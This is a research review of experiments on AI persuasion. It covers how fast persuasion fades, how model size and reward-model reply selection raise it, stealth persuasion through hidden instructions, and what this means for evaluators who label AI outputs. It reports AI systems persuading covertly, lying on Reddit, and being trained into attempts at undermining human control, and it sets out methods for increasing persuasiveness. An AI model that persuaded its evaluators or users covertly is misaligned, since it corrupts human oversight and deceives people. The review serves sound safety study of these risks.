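Human persuaders have produced both lasting and short-lived changes too. In a field experiment published in 2011, a candidate for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize the timing and amount of television advertising. Support rose sharply where the advertisements ran, then fell back within about a week. Seth Hill and colleagues found in 2013 that most of the effect of advertising disappeared within days, although some of it lasted at least six weeks in the 2000 presidential race.

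David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that canvassers in Miami reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months by talking with them on their doorsteps for about ten minutes. The canvassers used deep canvassing, in which they ask voters to talk about their own experiences and to imagine someone else's position.

An AI version of the method had a smaller and less durable effect. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 Americans talked with an AI about immigration or a neutral subject. The immigration conversations reduced prejudice by 0.13 SD and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15 SD. Five weeks later, 30% to 40% of these effects remained.

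### Why one half-life is not enough

If persuasion faded the way a radioactive substance decays, losing the same fraction in every month, a single number would describe it. That number is the half-life, the time an effect takes to fall by half. With a half-life of h months, the share left after t months is

retention = (1/2)^(t/h).

In the 2026 contest, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. Taking the gap as ten months, the half-life h is 10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9/1.9), or about 3.6 months. At that rate, 83% of an effect should remain after one month. Some participants had waited only about five months, but even if all of them had, 68% should remain after one month.

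Here is how that half-life compares with retention in other studies:

| Subject of the AI conversation | Time since the conversation | Retention measured | Retention predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 14 days | About 100% | 92% |
| US presidential candidates | More than a month | 26% to 34% | 83% at most |
| Immigration | 5 weeks | 30% to 40% | 80% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% | 68% |

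The predictions are far too high for the two political subjects and too low for conspiracy theories. An earlier British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that only about two-fifths of the effect on policy views remained after a month.

For political views, the figures fit a curve that drops quickly and then flattens. If 35% of an effect is left after one month and 15% after ten, the half-life is about three weeks during the first month, then lengthens to about seven months.

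We would expect a curve of this shape if persuasion has several components that fade at different speeds. For example, if 60% of an effect came from passing impressions with a half-life of one week, and 40% from a more durable component with a half-life of six months, 39% of the effect would be left after one month and 13% after ten months. The impressions would be nearly gone within the first month, so the later decline would depend on the durable component. The curve would have a similar shape if some people forgot quickly and others slowly.

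These comparisons combine studies that differed in their participants, AI systems, subjects and ways of calculating retention. Views on British policies may have held up well for a month and faded later, in which case a single half-life could fit them. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask comparable people about the same subject at several times, perhaps after a day, a week, a month and six months.

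If an AI's influence on evaluators fades mostly at the start, a developer can remove much of it by waiting a month before acting on their advice about guidelines. Waiting a second month would remove much less.

### Facts and effort

One explanation for why some changes of belief last is that new facts stay with people longer than passing impressions do. There is good evidence that facts make the effect larger. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points after the usual conversation but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Most other changes to the setup made no detectable difference, including telling the AI to inform instead of persuade, halving the length of its answers, and presenting the conversation as a debate.

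Deference to a machine does not seem to be the cause either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) that the AI label is a disadvantage.

But these experiments compared beliefs minutes after the conversation, so they show that facts make the change bigger, but not whether facts make it last. The AIs in the British contest also relied on facts, and most of their effect still faded, so facts alone can't be enough to make a change last.

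The kind of question may matter more. Someone who learns that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong has lost a reason to believe it, and little in daily life will restore that reason. A view on nuclear power also depends on values, party loyalty and the latest news, which still influence people after the conversation ends. This would explain the pattern, though the experiments do not test it directly. Some beliefs that matter in labelling, such as whether a certain chemical is safe to heat, are closer to the conspiracy case because they are about facts.

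People may also keep a conclusion after they have forgotten the reasons for it. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, participants who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. An evaluator could keep trusting a certain kind of answer without being able to say what the AI had told them, which would make the influence hard to detect by asking them.

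A second explanation is that attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the subject, by asking questions or defending their view, according to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that PsyPost summarizes. Deep canvassing by humans fits this explanation, and so does the humility study, whose participants had to produce their own examples.

Other results fit the theory less well. In *Just the Facts*, a single message from the AI, with no conversation, achieved about 79% of the full effect on conspiracy beliefs (interval 58% to 101%). That was an immediate effect, so a conversation might still help the change last. But people in the British contest also had a back-and-forth discussion, and the AI's deep canvassing still lost more than half its effect in five weeks. Perhaps typing replies to a chatbot is not the kind of effort the theory refers to.

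### Missing participants and obliging ones

Persuasion may look more durable than it is if people who drifted back to their old beliefs were less likely to answer a second survey. In the 2024 conspiracy study, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9).

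*Just the Facts* reports that nearly equal shares of the two groups, 78.0% and 78.7%, answered the first follow-up. This makes bias from dropout less likely, but it also suggests that more people were missing than the 14% in the original article. Dropout was a more serious problem in the study after Kirk's killing, where adjusting for who came back removed the clearest sign of a lasting effect.

Participants might also give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If so, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds should have made belief fall further. When Costello and colleagues did this, belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than without the warning. Also, few people are likely to remember, one or two months later, what they guessed the researchers wanted.

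The humility study is more vulnerable to this problem because participants learned in the conversation that humility is valuable, then rated their own humility on a questionnaire two weeks later.

Neither problem easily explains the contrast between politics and conspiracy theories. The British contest was vulnerable to both problems, yet most of its effect had faded.

### What people hear afterwards

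Between the conversation and the follow-up, people go on reading, talking and watching the news, and much of what they encounter about politics opposes their new view. The follow-up to the AI's deep canvassing took place during the 2024 presidential election, when immigration was a major issue, so participants had probably heard many arguments on the other side. But opposing arguments do not always reverse a change of belief. In Miami, the voters whom canvassers had persuaded still supported a law against discrimination after Broockman and Kalla showed them arguments against it.

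If someone who has given up a conspiracy theory looks the subject up, most reliable sources will support what the AI told them. The main pressure to return to the old belief would come from friends and relatives who share it. *Just the Facts* found that the AI lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with a control conversation, even among the quarter of participants with the most support from such people. But the study measured belief straight after the conversation, before those friends and relatives could respond.

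If this explanation is right, a false belief should fade faster than a true one wherever people are likely to come across the truth. That would protect evaluators well on subjects that are often in the news, but it would do little for an evaluator whom an AI has convinced that flawed code is secure, unless someone else checks the code and tells them.

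## Do larger or better trained models persuade more?

Even if most of an AI's influence fades, each new generation of models could start with more. The optimistic argument's third premise, that persuasion effects grow little as systems become more capable, is roughly right if "more capable" means larger. But selecting a model's replies by how people are likely to react can make a weak model about 50% more persuasive. Evaluators' feedback also consists of people's reactions.

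The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which reports three experiments with British adults run between December 2024 and May 2025. The 42,357 participants gave 76,977 responses. Each participant typed back and forth with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, while the model argued for one of 707 political positions.

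### The gain from size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power that went into its pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 pp to the persuasion effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). If C is a model's computing power and C₀ that of a leading model in mid-2025, which moved people by about 10.6 pp, the fitted line is

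effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀).

Ten times the computing power would therefore raise the effect to 12.2 pp, and a hundred times would raise it to 13.8 pp. Doubling the effect would take almost five million times as much. That extrapolation goes too far to be reliable, but it shows how slowly persuasion grows with computing power.

Larger models often get better training as well, which could make size look more important than it is. To separate the two, the researchers gave the same basic training in conversation to models of different sizes that anyone can download. Persuasion rose by 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) for each tenfold increase in size. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved people by 1.2 pp, and the largest, with 405 billion, by 8.7 pp.

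Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the gain was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to rule out a benefit from size, but other differences mattered more. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 pp for Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 pp, although the two are thought to be the same size. On the fitted line, a gain that large corresponds to about 160 times the computing power.

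OpenAI has not explained what it changed between the two versions, so we can't tell whether training on people's preferences caused the gain. But seven months of ordinary product development increased persuasiveness more than any likely increase in model size would.

Size matters even less for single messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American issues. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. According to Bocconi University's account, the benefit of size disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was readable and on topic. Most models can write 200 relevant words, so a larger model has little room to do better. A conversation is harder because the model also has to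 answer objections, which may be why size still helped there.

### Newer models and different developers

Newer models from different companies still differ greatly in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the share of people who took the AI's side afterwards, so their percentage points are not comparable with those above.

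In the November experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7% more people than a placebo did, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These overall figures are imprecise because the effects depended heavily on which side the AI took. Claude, for example, persuaded 26.2% of people when it argued for a policy but 11.8% when it argued against one. The four models ranked in the same order on both issues. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, the effect was 16.7% for Claude and 10.7% for Grok.

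General ability does not explain that order well. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models, yet at its release xAI reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. Their best evidence comes from comparing AI with campaign advertisements. An earlier experiment in a similar setting found no clear difference between the two, but in August 2025 the models won over 20.3% of people on immigration, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video. This counts against premise 3, but the experiments used different models at different times, so we can't tell which improvement was responsible.

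*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also summarizes experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were more persuasive, especially models that reason at length before answering. Pre-training size doesn't capture gains from this kind of reasoning, so persuasion could grow faster with overall ability than the trend line for size suggests.

A rough comparison over time, though, shows no large gain. The AI systems in the contest with human experts, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran until May 2026, averaged 13.9 pp. The best combinations of model, training and instructions in the earlier British experiments had reached about 15.9 pp. The proposals differed, and nobody had trained the 2026 systems specifically to persuade, so this is weak evidence that progress has been slow.

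### Training on people's reactions

In the second and third British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to train models to persuade. They tested two methods.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers kept the quarter of conversations from the first experiment in which people had moved further than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. They then trained two downloadable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, on about 9,000 of these conversations. The models became more accurate, but their persuasion effect rose by only 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance.

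The second method was reward modelling, and it worked much better:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations along with participants' opinions before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off at various points and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the part so far, how far the person would have moved by the end. This was the reward model.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies each time the participant sent a message.
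4. The reward model scored every reply, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter model from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, a gain of 51%, and that of the 405-billion-parameter model from 7.6 to 9.8 pp. The companies' own models gained only 0.63 pp on average, on top of an effect of about 9.8 pp.

A little statistics helps to explain the difference. Suppose the possible replies vary in their true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with the truth. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the highest-scoring of n replies should improve the reply by

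ρ × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is the average height of the largest of n random draws, in standard deviations. It is about 1.6 for 12 replies, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. Writing more replies therefore helps slowly, and if the replies are nearly alike, σ is small and there is little to gain however many the model writes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is what happened with the companies' models, which tend to give consistent answers.

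The improved small model matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in persuasiveness, but not the March 2025 version or GPT-4.5. Most of its improvement came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o choosing its replies, so the complete system included a large commercial model, and the experiment does not show that someone could run it on a laptop. These results qualify Hackenburg's statement, quoted in University of Oxford (2025), that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

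### The resemblance to training on evaluators

Reward modelling for persuasion works much like RLHF, since both use a model's predictions of people's reactions to decide which answers the system favours. A larger model has learned more from text, but nobody has selected its replies for their effect on people. The gain from reward modelling is therefore a better indication of what an optimizer could do with evaluators' reactions than the gain from size is.

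The British experiment differs from ordinary training in two important ways, which point in opposite directions. Its reward model predicted changes of opinion, whereas developers usually reward approval. A model trained on approval would learn to persuade only where persuading people wins their approval, so this difference makes the experiment look worse than ordinary training.

But the experiment also used a weak kind of optimization. The reward model picked each reply from 12 or 20 that the language model had written, and the language model itself did not change. RLHF does change it, so replies that were once rare can become typical. The replies to choose from were also all written under the same instructions, so the reward model could not switch from storytelling to facts when facts would have worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their gain as a likely lower bound.

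### Other attempts to train persuaders

A newer experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse pattern, also with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Of the 835 American participants, 515 read texts on ten issues by one of three versions of this model, and the others read neutral texts or texts by GPT-4. The researchers first trained the Llama model on web pages about conspiracy theories, mainly to stop it from refusing to write persuasive texts. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments then increased its effect by 0.30 SD. A further stage, which used pairs of arguments for the same claim to teach the model to prefer whichever had moved people more, added only 0.03 SD.

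The two results may not conflict. The British models could already hold a conversation and argue a case before fine-tuning, but a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites may still have had to learn how to write an argument. The preference stage also reused the data from the fine-tuning stage, so the model may have learned little more from it.

One reason to give this experiment less weight is that the researchers did not preregister it. Another is that GPT-4 persuaded readers no more than a neutral text did, even when it was told to persuade and given personal details about each reader. That result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments and suggests that something about the texts or the setting made persuasion unusually difficult.

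Recording how people's opinions change is expensive, so some researchers train persuaders on simulated people instead. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another language model. The trained model also became better at persuading models that were not used in its training, though it remained less persuasive than leading models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives each simulated person a hidden psychological profile that the persuader must infer during the conversation.

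Success at persuading simulated people may not carry over to real people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of which arguments would persuade and what had actually persuaded people. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to novelty and emotion. But better simulations may be possible. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary simulated people scored 64 for how humanlike their changes of belief were. A version that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81, about the same as real people's 80. If such simulations prove reliable, developers could optimize for persuasion without needing tens of thousands of human conversations.

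Training can also make a model try to persuade when nobody has asked it to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless persuasive texts, then measured how often it tried to persuade people on other subjects. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 25% to 33% on topics that involve undermining human control. These are rates of attempts, not successes, but they suggest that training a model to persuade on harmless subjects could also make it try to persuade on subjects where oversight matters.

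### Instructions, personal details and accuracy

A developer can also make a model more persuasive by changing its instructions, without any training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, including a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing both did worse than the plain request.

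Here are the main gains from the British experiments side by side:

| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Reward model, Llama 8B | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, Llama 405B | 7.6 | 2.1 | 28% |
| Reward model, companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 | 4% |
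| Instruction to use facts | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personal details about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The personal details included age, party, initial opinion and the reasons for it. Using these details added less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used.

The benefit of asking for facts depends on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4% to 11.0% of people. They also had a model rate the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved, while urging them to take a concrete action had a strong one. People who were already changing their minds may have prompted more calls to action, so the technique may not have caused the change. Still, the findings weaken the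 idea that giving many facts is the only reliable way for an AI to persuade.

In the British experiments, greater persuasiveness usually came with more inaccurate claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Reward modelling lowered the share by 2.2 percentage points for the two Llama models. In the most persuasive combinations, which moved initial opponents by 26.1 percentage points, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

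The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that models asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, rewarding persuasion alone would produce more false claims, and evaluators would have more errors to catch in more convincing answers.

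### One month later

The first British experiment included a follow-up after a month, for conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

| | Immediately (pp) | After a month (pp) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Second conversation, on another issue | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Single written message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

Hackenburg and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups at both times, and the conversations clearly had some lasting effect. But the first conversation's advantage over a written message shrank from almost 3 percentage points on the day to 0.2 percentage points later.

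The same could be true of the gains from reward modelling. They come from later experiments that had no follow-up, and the reward model learned to predict opinions at the end of a conversation, not a month later. If the gains fade as quickly as the extra effect of conversation did, training for persuasion would be a much greater threat to labels than to slow decisions about guidelines.

### Systems well beyond today's

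Whether premise 3 will hold for much stronger systems depends partly on why reward modelling improved the companies' models so little. There may be a limit to how far people's views can move in nine minutes, in which case better training would not help much either. Alternatively, the replies may have been too similar for picking the best one to help much, and a method that changed the model itself might achieve more. None of these experiments trained a leading model by reinforcement learning on real people's changes of belief, which could distinguish these possibilities.

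The trend line for model size is also a poor guide if future systems persuade differently. AI lost its lead over expert debaters when researchers held it to human typing speed and shorter messages, which suggests that its present advantage depends on producing a lot of material quickly. That advantage is limited by how fast people can read. A more capable system might instead find the one argument that matters most to a particular person, and we can't tell from the results for today's models how much that would add.

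Finally, nearly all of these results come from a single sitting with a stranger. A system that worked with the same evaluator for months could build a record of being right, learn which explanations that person tends to accept, and wait for a good moment to raise a subject. Those abilities could improve greatly between model generations even if the effect of a nine-minute conversation barely changed.

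## How much does hidden persuasion achieve in everyday use?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a set subject with an AI that overtly argued for one side. A chatbot in everyday use could instead try stealth persuasion, slipping arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user. Grok, xAI's chatbot, did this clumsily in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

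The best test of a subtler version found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for about three months. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

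### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, using it for tasks such as planning trips. Velez and colleagues then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Stealth:** 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of UBI.
- **Control:** 1,106 people had the same assistant without those instructions.
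- **Overt:** 632 people also had the unmodified assistant, but the final survey included one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The assistant had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, then add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

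After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 SD further toward the assistant's side than those of people who used the unmodified assistant (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). If we treat support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote, stealth persuasion changed the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and overt persuasion changed it by 21.

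Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also found no detectable effect, and the estimates did not rise over time.

Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the overt effect just after the conversation, but many people in the stealth group had last heard about UBI days or weeks before the final survey. In the earlier British experiments, about two-fifths of an overt effect remained after a month. The same fading would reduce the overt effect here from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which could have shown how long each effect lasted, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

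### Rare openings and weak arguments

The assistant seldom found a chance to mention UBI, doing so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, or roughly two per person in eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

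The assistant would have had even fewer chances with other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American users' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

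But rarity does not fully explain the small effect. To estimate what happened to the people the assistant actually reached, the researchers divided the average effect by the difference that the hidden instructions made to exposure. The instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assistant's side by 51 percentage points, so

effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

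Even among people who heard the arguments, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.068 (interval 0.000 to 0.136), about a fifth of the overt effect. This estimate assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never heard the arguments.

The models could persuade more strongly than this. In a test with 1,000 people before the launch, a single conversation about UBI moved views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option. In the main experiment, the sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A passing remark that short leaves little room for the many factual claims that seem to make AI persuasive.

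Hearing more of these remarks did not change people's views more either. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Both numbers are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about someone who hears hundreds of such remarks.

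Recent exposure may matter more. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI shortly before the final survey:

| Last opening before the survey | Effect on the whole group (SD) | Effect on people reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| Within 7 days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Everyone, with or without an opening | 0.034 | 0.068 |

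We would expect this if a small effect faded within days. But the researchers thought of this analysis after the experiment, and people with a recent opening may differ from the rest. For example, they probably used the chatbot more, and the effect seemed larger among heavy users anyway.

### Hidden motives in a direct conversation

A test on the same platform before the UBI experiment separates the effect of secrecy from that of brevity. For nine days in July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms, and steer web searches toward favourable sources. It gave the other half a balanced account.

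The one-sided assistant moved views by 0.168 SD (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about UBI. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, then fell to 0.03 at nine weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The effect on one factual belief faded less than the other effects. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided assistant were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

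The test was not preregistered, and its figures measure the difference between a one-sided and a balanced conversation, which may be smaller than the full effect of the one-sided conversation. Still, hidden persuasion clearly can work when the conversation is about the subject in question. The UBI experiment tried to persuade people through passing remarks, and that failed.

### What users noticed

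People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased (0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried hidden persuasion on its customers could lose some of them.

Participants may have detected the hidden persuasion, but the signs that they did are faint. The overt conversation raised the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 SD, twelve times as much as the stealth conversation did. The stealth group also trusted the assistant as much as other participants did and sent it about as many messages. Ordinary users would probably notice less, because everyone in the study had been told at the start that they might encounter persuasive information.

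The researchers also ran a small test directly relevant to training. They took 437 messages that the assistant had answered with a stealth reply, had a model write an overtly persuasive reply to each, and scored both replies with a publicly available reward model. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher. The gap was 0.76 SD when the overt reply mentioned UBI, and there was no gap when it didn't.

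A system trained with that reward model would therefore learn to avoid blatant advocacy, but would face less pressure to avoid subtle persuasion. But the test did not compare stealth replies with replies that contained no persuasion, so we can't tell whether the reward model would penalize subtle persuasion too.

### The missing influence outside the laboratory

The UBI experiment supports an argument that other writers had already made using evidence from elections. Simon, who thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Those figures include the cost of reaching people, which is why AI saves only a fairly modest amount despite its large advantage in the laboratory.

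Tadepalli calls the laboratory results "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for similar effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, which lost badly. Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

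According to Tadepalli, foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Some of this evidence is weak. Advertisements made with AI aren't conversations, so their failure is little evidence of how well AI persuades in conversation. Too many things affect an election to infer the effect of one technology from the result. The text-message figures are more useful because they show where the process failed. Hardly anyone replied, so the chatbot's skill at arguing was barely tested.

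Linch describes a counterexample, an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. They lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch accepts that the experiment was unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since an AI trying to gain power would not follow ethical rules either.

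This fits with the failures elsewhere, because the forum's users had asked for arguments and were ready to read them, just as paid volunteers are. AI persuasion seems to work wherever people pay attention to it, but most voters don't pay attention to it.

### Warnings and familiarity

People can also resist an argument that does reach them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the view most economists share. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, along with facts that seemed to tie OpenAI's chief executive to that party. Reading this reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%). In the transcripts, these participants wrote more and argued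 back more.

A milder warning had no effect. It said that AI systems may be biased even though their developers try to prevent it, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word.

But another general warning cut the change in people's views by an estimated 48% (37% to 60%) across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that developers or users can prompt an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. Telling people which side the AI would take did not reduce the change further.

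The 48% figure may overstate the warning's effect. On the 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that change by about 2.1 points on average, which would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so the safest conclusion is that the warning removed between a quarter and a half of the persuasive effect.

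The main difference between the two general warnings was that one described an AI that makes mistakes and the other an AI that might be trying to change the reader's mind. If that difference explains the results, guidelines that only tell evaluators to watch for errors may do little against persuasion.

A longer lesson can help too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. It reports that the exercise lowered people's odds of being persuaded, but that neither their knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted who was persuaded.

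Resistance to persuasion can also keep people from accepting accurate arguments. In the ChatGPT experiment, the AI argued for what economists believe is true, and 34% of people who saw no warning gave up their misconception, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. An evaluator who has learned to distrust an AI's arguments may also reject the good ones.

People do not seem to resist an AI much by default. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI rather than a human, and were persuaded more as a result. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing no point in arguing with something that won't change its mind. Participants who were given the goal of persuading their partner argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants read a single message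 they could not answer. In the study of health conspiracy beliefs, however, the AI label made persuasion less effective.

Familiarity may lower resistance further. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the AI had access to earlier conversations or information from a questionnaire, while for others it had no information about them. In every group, people came to see the AI as more competent, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice.

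Personal information did not make closeness or perceived competence grow faster. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalized version than from the plain one, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without an AI, and the topic changed every day, so some of the increase over the week could have other causes. The study also tested advice that people had come for, not arguments against their views.

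### From users to evaluators

Velez and colleagues did not study evaluators, so any application of their results to labelling is inference, and the inference points in both directions.

The scarcity of openings would not protect an evaluator. Someone using a chatbot at home can talk about recipes for eight weeks and never hear about UBI, but an evaluator has to read whatever the system writes. If an evaluator read 100 answers a day and 3.4% of them contained a persuasive aside, they would see more asides in one day than the average member of the stealth group saw in eight weeks. And if the system benefits from convincing the evaluator that its answer is good, it doesn't need to wait for an opening, because the evaluator is already judging the answer's quality.

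The social media test is a better guide to labelling than the UBI experiment because evaluators, like paid volunteers, are already paying attention. Participants in the social media test also had a particular subject to discuss and did not know that the assistant favoured one side.

Still, 0.068 SD is a very small effect on people who did receive the message, and it counts against the idea that a few well-placed remarks could quietly reshape an evaluator's opinions. It is unknown whether hundreds could. The recency figures suggest the effect may be larger shortly after reading, when evaluators give their labels, but even 0.14 SD is far below the effect of an overt conversation.

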